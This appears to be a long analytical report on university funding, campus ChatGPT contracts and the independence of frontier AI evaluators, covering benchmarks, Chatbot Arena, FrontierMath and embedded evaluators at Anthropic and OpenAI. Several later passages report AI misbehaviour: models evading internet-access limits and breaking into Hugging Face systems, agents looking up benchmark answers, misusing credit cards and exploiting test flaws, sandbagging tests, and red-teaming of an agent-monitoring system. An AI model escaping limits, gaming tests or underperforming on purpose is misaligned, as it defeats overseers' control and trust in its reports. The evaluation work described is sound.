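American public universities increasingly rely on students for money that states used to provide. In the AAUP's *What Does AI Do?*, Daniel Greene, an information scholar at the University of Maryland and a member of the association's AI committee, writes that state funding per student has been roughly flat since 2010 in Maryland and most other states. He attributes much of the strain to the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". Universities have to raise pay as factories do, or lose staff, but professors teach much as they did sixty years ago, so the same teaching costs more every year.

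The supply of students is also shrinking. American births peaked in 2007, so the number of 18-year-olds began to fall around 2025. International students often pay full price and can fill some of the gap, but they need visas, and Greene writes that federal staff have searched visa holders' social media for excuses to deport them. A famous research university can usually admit more of its applicants, but a small college that depends on tuition may have to close departments.

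Research money fell at the same time. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation canceled or suspended 7,840 grants and awarded about 25% fewer new ones than they had in the previous decade. Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) cite these figures in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, alongside a survey by their organization, the nonprofit Ithaka S+R. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and drew 4,003 responses from researchers at American universities and colleges.

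In the survey, 8% of respondents said a federal grant of theirs was canceled in 2025, and 40% said federal policy had reduced the research money available to them. Many respondents, including most of the 357 in fine art, had no federal grant to lose, so the share of grant holders who had one canceled must be higher than 8%. Among computer scientists, 38% reported a reduction in research money, about the same as everyone else, though only 73 of them took part.

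The survey's most direct evidence on academic freedom comes from the 21 states that, by late 2025, restricted teaching on subjects such as race and gender. In those states, 29% of the researchers surveyed said they had avoided some research topics because of state law or policy. Across all states, 25% of respondents disagreed that their president or chancellor advocated for their academic freedom, and 37% disagreed that their governing board did. Respondents trusted department heads most.

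These percentages are rough because only about 3% of the people invited responded, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had avoided a topic for fear of offending a company. Still, the results suggest that many academics will change their research agenda under pressure, and that a sizable minority would not count on the president's office for help.

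Universities that lose public money could find company money more attractive. Britt Paris of Rutgers University, who chairs the American Association of University Professors' AI committee, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that faculty fear administrators are "racing to get involved with tech companies" to replace lost public funding. Nobody has yet shown that the universities that lost the most federal money signed more deals with AI companies.

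### Promote AI or play it down?

Most universities sell degrees in AI and also in fields like accounting or translation. They therefore gain if applicants think AI will transform the economy, but also if applicants think it can't do an accountant's or translator's work well.

Greene describes a rush to promote AI, in which many colleges found money for an AI institute, and perhaps an AI degree, within barely a year. He thinks they were copying prestigious universities to reassure politicians, employers and donors. He also suspects that credit-rating agencies encourage the copying, so that a university without AI programs might have to pay more to borrow. But he doesn't count the new programs or give an example of a rating that changed. Universities may also have started AI degrees because students wanted them and the subject had become important.

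The Chronicle's 2025 survey of 431 administrators and 412 faculty members gives some numbers. Anft (2025), in *Will AI Reshape the Value Proposition of Higher Ed?*, reports these answers, among others:

| Survey answer | Administrators | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| My institution has promoted its use of AI | 47% | 41% |
| I am concerned that AI will reduce the perceived value of a degree | 63% | 76% |
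| AI is overhyped and won't dramatically change the value of college | 25% | 30% |
| AI will force institutions to consider hiring fewer faculty | 16% | 23% |

Many respondents also saw a commercial reason for universities to appear enthusiastic about AI. About two-thirds expected applicants to see a campus that used AI heavily as innovative or a necessary evolution, and roughly the same share expected a campus that limited AI to look outdated or out of step with employers.

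The survey is only weak evidence that universities play down AI to protect their degrees. Faculty were more worried than administrators about the value of a degree, but only five percentage points more likely to call AI overhyped. The question was also about the value of college, not what AI can do. Most people who worried about the value of degrees did so because they took AI seriously.

An essay from Ithaka S+R on the value of higher education is a better example of the second incentive. It lists what AI does least well, including exercising judgment, building trust and persuading people, and argues that colleges should protect the seminars, mentoring and group work that develop these abilities. This may be good advice, but it also suits colleges because they sell seminars and mentoring. Lists of what AI can't do also tend to go out of date quickly.

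Both incentives can support the sales pitch that AI is powerful enough that students need to learn it, but not powerful enough to replace the college that teaches it. Companies can also use fear to sell AI to colleges. CollegeVine, which sells AI agents to colleges, paid for The Chronicle's survey, though The Chronicle was responsible for the content. CollegeVine's advertisement in the report cites the finding that 70% of respondents worried about the value of degrees, and urges colleges to act now.

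Any effect on research has to be inferred. A university that markets itself as a leader in AI may prefer its professors to talk about medical discoveries rather than chatbots and suicide. One that feels threatened by AI may welcome research showing that chatbots make mistakes but be slow to accept that they are becoming very capable. The second bias could produce plenty of criticism of AI companies, but critics who underrate a model may miss its dangers. Testing either idea would require comparing research at universities with different financial stakes in AI.

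### California State University

California State University (Cal State) is the largest public four-year university system in the United States. In January 2025 it agreed to pay OpenAI $16.92 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. According to DeHoyos's student newspaper opinion article, *A dirty secret in disguise*, the contract covered 40,000 users at first and 500,000 from July 2025. Cal State kept ownership of what its users typed and received, and OpenAI agreed not to train its models on that data.

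Cal State did not seek competing bids for its ChatGPT deployment. OpenAI called the deployment the largest use of ChatGPT by any single organization in the world, according to Campus Technology's *California State University Launches Systemwide ChatGPT Edu Deployment* (2025). Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that Cal State's leaders want it to become the nation's first AI-powered university system, and quotes the chancellor, Mildred García, saying that no other system was doing anything like this "at this scale".

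Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that the announcement surprised faculty and students, and that some of them refuse to use the product. By March 2026, more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing the contract (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*). According to the petition, on Action Network, ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot that differs from the free version only in privacy and security, and it could harm students' mental health.

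Cal State renewed the contract in May 2026 at $13 million a year for three years. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the system was facing $144 million in budget cuts at the time. Officials said access to AI tools was essential to preparing students for the future. Some professors agreed. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State argued that without the contract, some students would have to use a limited free version and everyone's data would be less secure. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at the Cal Poly Maritime Academy, thought worries about made-up answers and mental health were a reason for universities to take part rather than "standing outside it".

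### The University of California

The University of California (UC), a separate system that includes Berkeley and UCLA, made its first systemwide agreement with OpenAI in June 2024, according to the University of California's *OpenAI* (2024). Campuses bought their own accounts under it. On November 19, 2026, UC announced that it would buy access centrally for a year from December 1. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) gives the price as $1.2 million a year.

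The fee covers the basic models, and campuses can buy credits for more advanced ones at a 20% discount, according to *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026). The agreement excludes UC's hospitals and lets UC buy from other companies. It doesn't require anyone to use AI, and faculty can decide whether to allow it in their courses. UC said it made the agreement because people across the university already used these tools, some students couldn't afford them, and negotiating terms could protect users' data.

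Faculty leaders objected mainly to how UC decided on the deal. The Academic Council, which represents faculty across the system, wrote to UC's president on October 30 to ask for a delay. The council learned of the final decision an hour before the public did. Its chair, Susannah Scott, wrote that faculty disagreed about the merits of the deal but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process". *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (Melhado, 2026) reports that faculty called the deal "unwise".

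A month earlier, the University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) argued that the faculty senate should have authority over AI. It cited a UC policy that requires the governing board to make sure that "the value of the diploma is not diluted".

The announcement also came at an awkward time, three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its models.

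### Do the contracts buy silence?

The universities pay OpenAI under these contracts, so the contracts are not bribes in any simple sense, and a customer can usually complain more freely than a grant recipient. The sums are also small, at well under 1% of Cal State's yearly budget of billions of dollars and less than a hundredth of 1% of UC's budget of tens of billions.

| System | Yearly price | Length | People covered | Yearly price per person |
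|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State (renewal) | $13 million | Three years | About 533,000 | $24 |
| University of Colorado | $2 million | Three years, renewable annually | More than 100,000 | Under $20 |
| University of California | $1.2 million | One year | About 565,000 | $2 |

The price could still matter, because a very low one resembles a gift that the company can take back. UC Davis had been paying $144 a year for each user, down from $240, according to its *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. Accounts for everyone at UC would have cost about $81 million at that rate, compared with about $14 million at Cal State's price per person. This comparison greatly exaggerates the discount, since most people would never have bought an account and the two deals may include different features. An administrator who hopes to renew in December 2027 would have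 some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but losing the discount would not endanger the university.

A contract could also restrict criticism directly. The accounts by Daily Bruin, DeHoyos and Faisal describe prices, data and ownership, but report no limit on what anyone may say about OpenAI. They may have missed one, so checking would require reading the full contracts. Commercial contracts often control how each side uses the other's name in publicity. Such a clause would normally apply to logos and press releases, and would not stop a professor from publishing a critical paper.

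Professors at Cal State and UC have criticized the deals under their own names, to reporters and to their presidents. At the University of Colorado, hundreds of people signed a letter of dissent against the university's agreement with OpenAI, according to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026). The university then postponed students' access from March until at least August at the request of its Faculty Council, according to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026). Faculty and staff got access on schedule.

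The protests are good evidence that the contracts don't silence faculty in general. If anything, the contracts gave many professors their first reason to criticize OpenAI. But the protests were mostly about teaching, cost and consultation, so they don't show whether a computer scientist at Cal State would hesitate to publish findings about a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT. A fair test would look at how researchers' publications about OpenAI changed after their university signed, and compare that with changes over the same period at universities that bought a rival's product or nothing.

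### Endorsement, habit and data

A university can help a company's reputation without restricting the company's critics. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State University, told a reporter that by providing ChatGPT, Cal State implied that it was "fine and safe to use". UC faculty similarly warned that their deal could signal "endorsement" of AI in all courses, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). A university that follows the Kalven Report's advice will take no official position on OpenAI, but giving the company's product to half a million people may look like taking one. Administrators can reply that universities also supply Microsoft Word without endorsing everything Microsoft does, but the comparison is weaker for a product whose safety is in dispute, especially when the chancellor promotes the deal at a press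 conference.

Habit could also affect what universities say. Under UC's agreement, campuses can use OpenAI's courses and offer workshops for staff, and the company will work with career centers to help students use AI in job applications. Once people have built courses and office routines around one chatbot, switching to another becomes inconvenient. But the contracts did not create most of this habit. In Cal State's 2025 survey, 84% of the students who responded said they used ChatGPT, and many would have used it without a contract. The effect of habit on criticism is also unclear, since people who use a tool every day may become fond of it or notice more of its faults.

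AI companies also formally advise Cal State on what students should learn. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on its AI Workforce Acceleration Board with students, faculty and administrators. The board identifies the AI skills that employers need, and a company with a seat can recommend skills that suit its own products, whether or not it has a contract with the university.

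Judging by university documents, access to data looks like a weaker route of influence. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* and Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* state that OpenAI does not train its models on the universities' data. Data security is one reason UC and California's community colleges may expand their own AI systems, according to a CalMatters article published by LAist. OpenAI still gains hundreds of thousands of student users who may become paying customers when they graduate.

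### Who has the most to lose?

Administrators are probably the least free to criticize an AI company that their university has hired. They negotiate with the company, look foolish if its product fails, and can lose their jobs if the board loses confidence in them. Greene recalls that in 2012 the University of Virginia's board tried to remove President Teresa Sullivan, partly because she was not enthusiastic enough about free online courses, which were then fashionable. She kept her job, but other presidents could easily conclude that doubting a popular technology is risky.

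Teaching staff without tenure are less involved in the contracts, but they have more reason to fear the product. A lecturer on a one-year appointment can lose it without being given a reason, and an administrator who has paid for a chatbot may hope to manage with fewer lecturers. Cal State's faculty have pushed for protection against this, according to *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Zinshteyn, 2026). Lecturers whose jobs depend on AI being a poor teacher have a conflict of interest when judging how well it teaches, as do administrators who bought it, though either group may still be right.

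Tenured researchers have the least to fear from a campus AI contract. Greene thinks managers control research less than any other part of academic work, because there are too many projects and too few people who understand them. A tenured computer scientist who criticizes OpenAI is more likely to worry about company research grants or access to models than about her university's ChatGPT subscription.

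Tenured professors can lose their jobs to budget cuts too. While Cal State was paying for its first contract, one of its campuses proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty, according to an article from the AAUP. Cal State's chancellor said the money for OpenAI came from "one-time funds", which could not have paid permanent salaries for long. The renewal is a larger commitment. If a professor costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, $13 million would employ about 87. A tenured critic laid off in a financial emergency would find it hard to prove that the criticism played a part.

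## Who evaluates frontier models now, and where do universities fit?

The companies that build frontier models do most of the testing themselves. Government institutes and a small group of nonprofits and firms test some models before release, and since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few of these outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of the evaluators they have announced for this work is a university. Universities write many of the widely used tests, but mostly run them on models that have already been released.

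### Who tests what, and who pays

| Evaluator | Examples | Usual access | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Everything, including unfinished models and users' records | The company |
| Government institutes | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AI Security Institute | Early versions of some models, by agreement with the company | Taxpayers |
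| Nonprofits and safety labs | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce | Early versions, and in a few cases inside access | Donors, company credits and sometimes company fees |
| Commercial firms | Accenture, Irregular, Goodfire, Artificial Analysis | Anything from the public product to inside access | AI companies, other customers and investors |
| Academic groups | Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley | Mostly released models | Universities, foundations, public grants and company credits |

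METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

The government institutes started with joint tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then known, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. OpenAI also made voluntary agreements with both governments, as it describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked who had tested OpenAI's o3 model before release, the company named the two institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). These testers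 received early versions as well as the final candidate.

Outside assessors who get early access to OpenAI's models sign nondisclosure agreements, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers all of them payment that never depends on their results, though some decline it. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require assessors to submit their papers for "review and approval in writing" before publishing them. Betty Dong's contract for her thyroid trial had a similar clause. OpenAI says it checks papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published after such a review. The clause would let OpenAI block an unfavorable result, though it isn't evidence that the company has ever done so. Another excerpt exempts academic findings about versions already on sale from the confidentiality rules,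 which helps most university researchers because they test those versions.

### What universities contribute

Academics have done a lot to make test results comparable. In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which ran 30 models through the same tests. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and the average model had results for only about 18% of HELM's core scenarios. The project used roughly $38,000 worth of commercial model access and 19,500 GPU-hours, which a well-funded university center can manage.

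The same center works on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how fine-grained the scoring is. For example, OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn points by being open about a bad practice. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the grades without special access.

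Princeton researchers lead the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents. For a 2025 paper, they ran 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They also examined the agents' records and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and that some had misused credit cards in flight-booking tests. HAL's funders include Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton, and OpenAI supplied credits for testing its models.

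OpenAI has since used HAL as evidence in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which argues that scores depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry. A footnote cites HAL's finding that switching harnesses changed both the score and the cost on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that also came from Princeton.

Companies take up academic benchmarks quickly. SWE-bench, from researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, tests whether a model can fix 2,294 real software problems. The best model solved about 2% of them in 2023, and within a year or two companies were leading their product announcements with their scores. OpenAI then had professional programmers check the problems and, together with the benchmark's creators, published a cleaned-up set of 500. This improved the test, since some of the original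 problems were unfair or impossible, but it also meant that a company being graded helped decide which problems were fair.

Some academics work on the rules for testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. Most of these researchers are at GovAI, a policy research organization, but one is at Harvard and another at Stanford.

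### How Chatbot Arena became a company

Chatbot Arena was the most influential academic evaluation of the chatbot era. Students and professors, mostly at Berkeley, started it in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate the models, much as chess federations use game results to rate players. The organizers had little trouble getting access, because companies wanted a high rank and submitted their models, including unreleased ones.

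The project ran on university resources, grants and donations, including some from Google's Kaggle platform and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In April 2025 its leaders announced that they were forming a company. It raised $100 million the following month, at a reported valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026, at $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to businesses, including the developers it ranks. The University of California's investment office co-led the first round, so the university has a financial stake in the company.

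In the same month the leaders announced the company, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of the site's comparisons. They worked at Cohere, an AI company, and at Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. They found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%.

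The operators replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading claims. They said they had described private testing publicly since March 2024 and any developer could use it, so it was not unfair for a company to submit more versions. They considered it pointless to list scores for models that the public couldn't try. They also noted that the 112% came from a fixed set of questions, not the live leaderboard, and disputed the study's count of open models.

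Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating up or down by about 5 points. The luckiest version will score about 10 points too high on average. Collecting fresh votes after release would remove that advantage, as the operators argued. But the versions usually differ, and a company that tries 27 can find the one whose style voters like best. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer that version. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what readers think the ranking measures. If they think it measures ability, a company with the time and staff to tune 27 versions can mislead them without breaking a rule.

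Meta's case was worse because the Llama 4 version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released was later ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they tightened it.

Cohere also has an interest here, since it builds models that compete on the leaderboard. But the critique had academic co-authors as well, so it did not rest on Cohere alone, and anyone could compare its claims about private testing with the operators' own statements. Chatbot Arena depended on AI companies' cooperation long before it took investors' money, so becoming a company made an existing problem more serious.

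### Who paid for FrontierMath?

In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, many of them written by university mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back for checking.

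Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. None of this shows that o3's score was false, but some mathematicians wrote problems without knowing whom they were working for, and readers judged the benchmark without knowing that one of the companies it ranked had seen most of the answers. A university that accepts money for a benchmark could avoid both problems by refusing any contract that delays naming the funder, and by publishing who can see the questions.

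### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators of frontier models mostly tested them from a distance. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing comes too late if evaluators see only the final version, because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before release. The risk also depends on how the company supervises its models, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

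An accident during OpenAI's internal testing supported the argument. The company's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. No test of a finished product could have caught this. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Earlier, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

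In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

Anthropic's main embedded evaluator is METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can require redactions, though. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. By Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company.

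Accenture is a consulting firm with a specialist AI business called Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture but admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

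OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, some as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
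| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce's staff take no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any request for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't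 publish anything about models that only OpenAI uses. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

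These terms are better than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier, because the assessors can now tell readers what is missing. But Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December, Apollo's head of research was also complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

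### What would count as a credible arrangement?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, published an open letter on September 18 with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies for at least the following:

- Independent evaluators, who control what they write and disclose their conflicts of interest. No AI company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
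- Several organizations with different expertise, free to explain where they disagree.
- Openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions, and a direct line to the company's board.
- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
- The same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customers' data, and private conversations with staff.

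The Forum also maintains AEF-1, a standard that lists operating conditions for evaluations. Evaluators can report how their own conditions compare with it, and Transluce will use it to document what OpenAI allowed.

OpenAI's pilots don't provide enough access. Accenture has trouble meeting the first condition because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to sell AI to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture may still do careful work, but a harsh report would put a valuable business relationship at risk.

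Professors from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard and several other universities signed the letter in a personal capacity. So did leaders of Transluce and staff at METR and SecureBio, who stand to gain if companies embed more evaluators. The letter warns that embedding should not replace broader access for independent researchers. Broader access would do more for universities than any of the letter's five conditions.

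### Are the nonprofits independent?

METR has the deepest access of any outside group, so critics have concentrated on it. The opinion essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of those employees. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving supported, and Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but can't prove it. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end their arrangement at any time.

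Most of these facts are matters of record, and an accounting firm with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit. But METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic's work. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Later that year Anthropic gave METR more access. That is decent evidence of METR's candor, though the criticism concerned an argument in a report and did not stop a product, and a review that delayed a profitable release would be a harder test.

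Redactions are a bigger problem for readers than METR's friendships. Anthropic has shown METR unredacted drafts since at least 2025, when it shared them for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) later examined five redactions in another Anthropic report and found that publishing the passages would have harmed the company somewhat without helping the public much. But that November, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that the evidence was missing, so readers at least know they are taking METR's word for those conclusions.

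Companies can also limit criticism earlier. Any of the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason. An evaluator who knows this may choose a gentler question at the start.

Something like industrial selection could also occur even if every evaluator is honest, because a company that picks its own evaluators will tend to pick people who share its view of which risks matter. OpenAI's first four assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These subjects are urgent, and outsiders can't study them any other way, but none of the assessments covers, for example, users who grow dependent on a chatbot.

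The same tests would disqualify many professors. Abdalla and Abdalla found that most of the professors whose histories they could establish had some past tie to a large technology company. A tenured professor's advantage over METR is a salary that doesn't depend on a small number of AI donors.

### Why is there no university among them?

Neither company has explained why its first embedded evaluators include no university. The simplest explanation is that they picked groups they already knew. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and Apollo had written several papers with OpenAI. Nobody required the companies to hold an open competition.

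Universities would have had practical difficulties even if a company had invited them. Transluce announced its agreement on November 13 for work starting in early December, while a university's contracts office can take months over unusual terms on secrecy and liability. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Few professors could spare that many experienced researchers or leave their teaching for that long.

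Confidentiality is probably the hardest problem. A doctoral student needs publishable results, and OpenAI's ban on publishing about internal-only models could remove a chapter from a thesis. American universities also rely on an exemption from export controls for research that they can publish freely, and they can lose it if a sponsor has the right to approve publication. Some, including Stanford, have policies that restrict secret research. OpenAI's protocols also include "cool off periods" for assessors, which could be awkward, depending on their length, for a student who hopes to join a rival company after graduating.

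Security is a weaker reason to prefer other evaluators over universities than it looks. Universities have open networks and many visitors, but METR also had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. Charnock and colleagues count security as an advantage of embedding evaluators in companies, because they can examine sensitive material on site without taking it away. Professors could work this way as safely as other evaluators.

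Pay matters mostly for recruitment. AI companies pay experienced engineers far more than universities can, and specialist nonprofits can offer full-time evaluation work that doesn't have to fit around an academic career. Some of the nonprofits began in universities. Transluce's founders came from Berkeley and MIT, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded SecureBio. So academic expertise reaches the companies, but often through people who have set up organizations outside the university, without the protection of tenure.

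### Which questions need inside access?

| Question | Access needed | Can academics answer it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give unsafe medical advice? | An ordinary account | Yes |
| Has a company disclosed how it collects data? | Public documents | Yes |
| What happens inside a model when it flatters a user? | The model's parameters | For open-weight models |
| Did a model behave well because it noticed the test? | Its raw reasoning | Seldom, for closed models |
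| Does training reward deception? | Training records and unfinished versions | Not for the leading closed models |
| Would the company catch an AI agent that misbehaved? | Live internal systems and staff | No |

Reading a model's raw reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a result. OpenAI's playbook describes a test by Apollo in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to fail deliberately, because a high score might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. An outsider would have seen only that reassuring result. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

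Other corrections require patience more than privileged access. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful attempts and threw out those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours. An academic team could do a similar review with an ordinary account if it saved a record of what the agent did.

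Money, rather than access, can limit an evaluation. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A laboratory that can afford only the smaller budget may conclude that a model is safer than it is.

Universities can study some questions about users on their own, but others require company data. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 volunteers and found that heavier daily use of ChatGPT was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. MIT could have recruited volunteers without OpenAI's help. But only OpenAI could run the companion study, which used software to search nearly 40 million conversations for emotional language without people reading them. An academic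 who wanted to check that result would have to ask OpenAI for the records.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluation trustworthy. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Academics may be able to help repeat the tests. Transluce can publish only about models that OpenAI has released, so if it publishes its questions and scoring, anyone with an ordinary account should be able to rerun the parts of its work that don't depend on raw reasoning or internal records.

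## Which arrangements protect independence, and at what cost?

Universities have three main ways to handle a researcher's conflict of interest. They can require the researcher to disclose it, limit what the researcher does, or cut the financial tie, which ethicists call sequestration. Disclosure is the easiest and most common, but there is little evidence that it reduces bias. Sequestration can end useful research along with the tie. In a few fields, companies pay for outside scrutiny but have no say in who carries it out, which may be the most promising model for AI.

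### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosure is supposed to let readers discount a study whose authors have a conflict of interest. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 838 peer reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About half of the reviewers received the authors' declarations before they rated a paper. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average rating of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from the others. Even when the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who received the declaration rated the paper no lower, although reviewers had believed that they could correct for conflicts they knew about.

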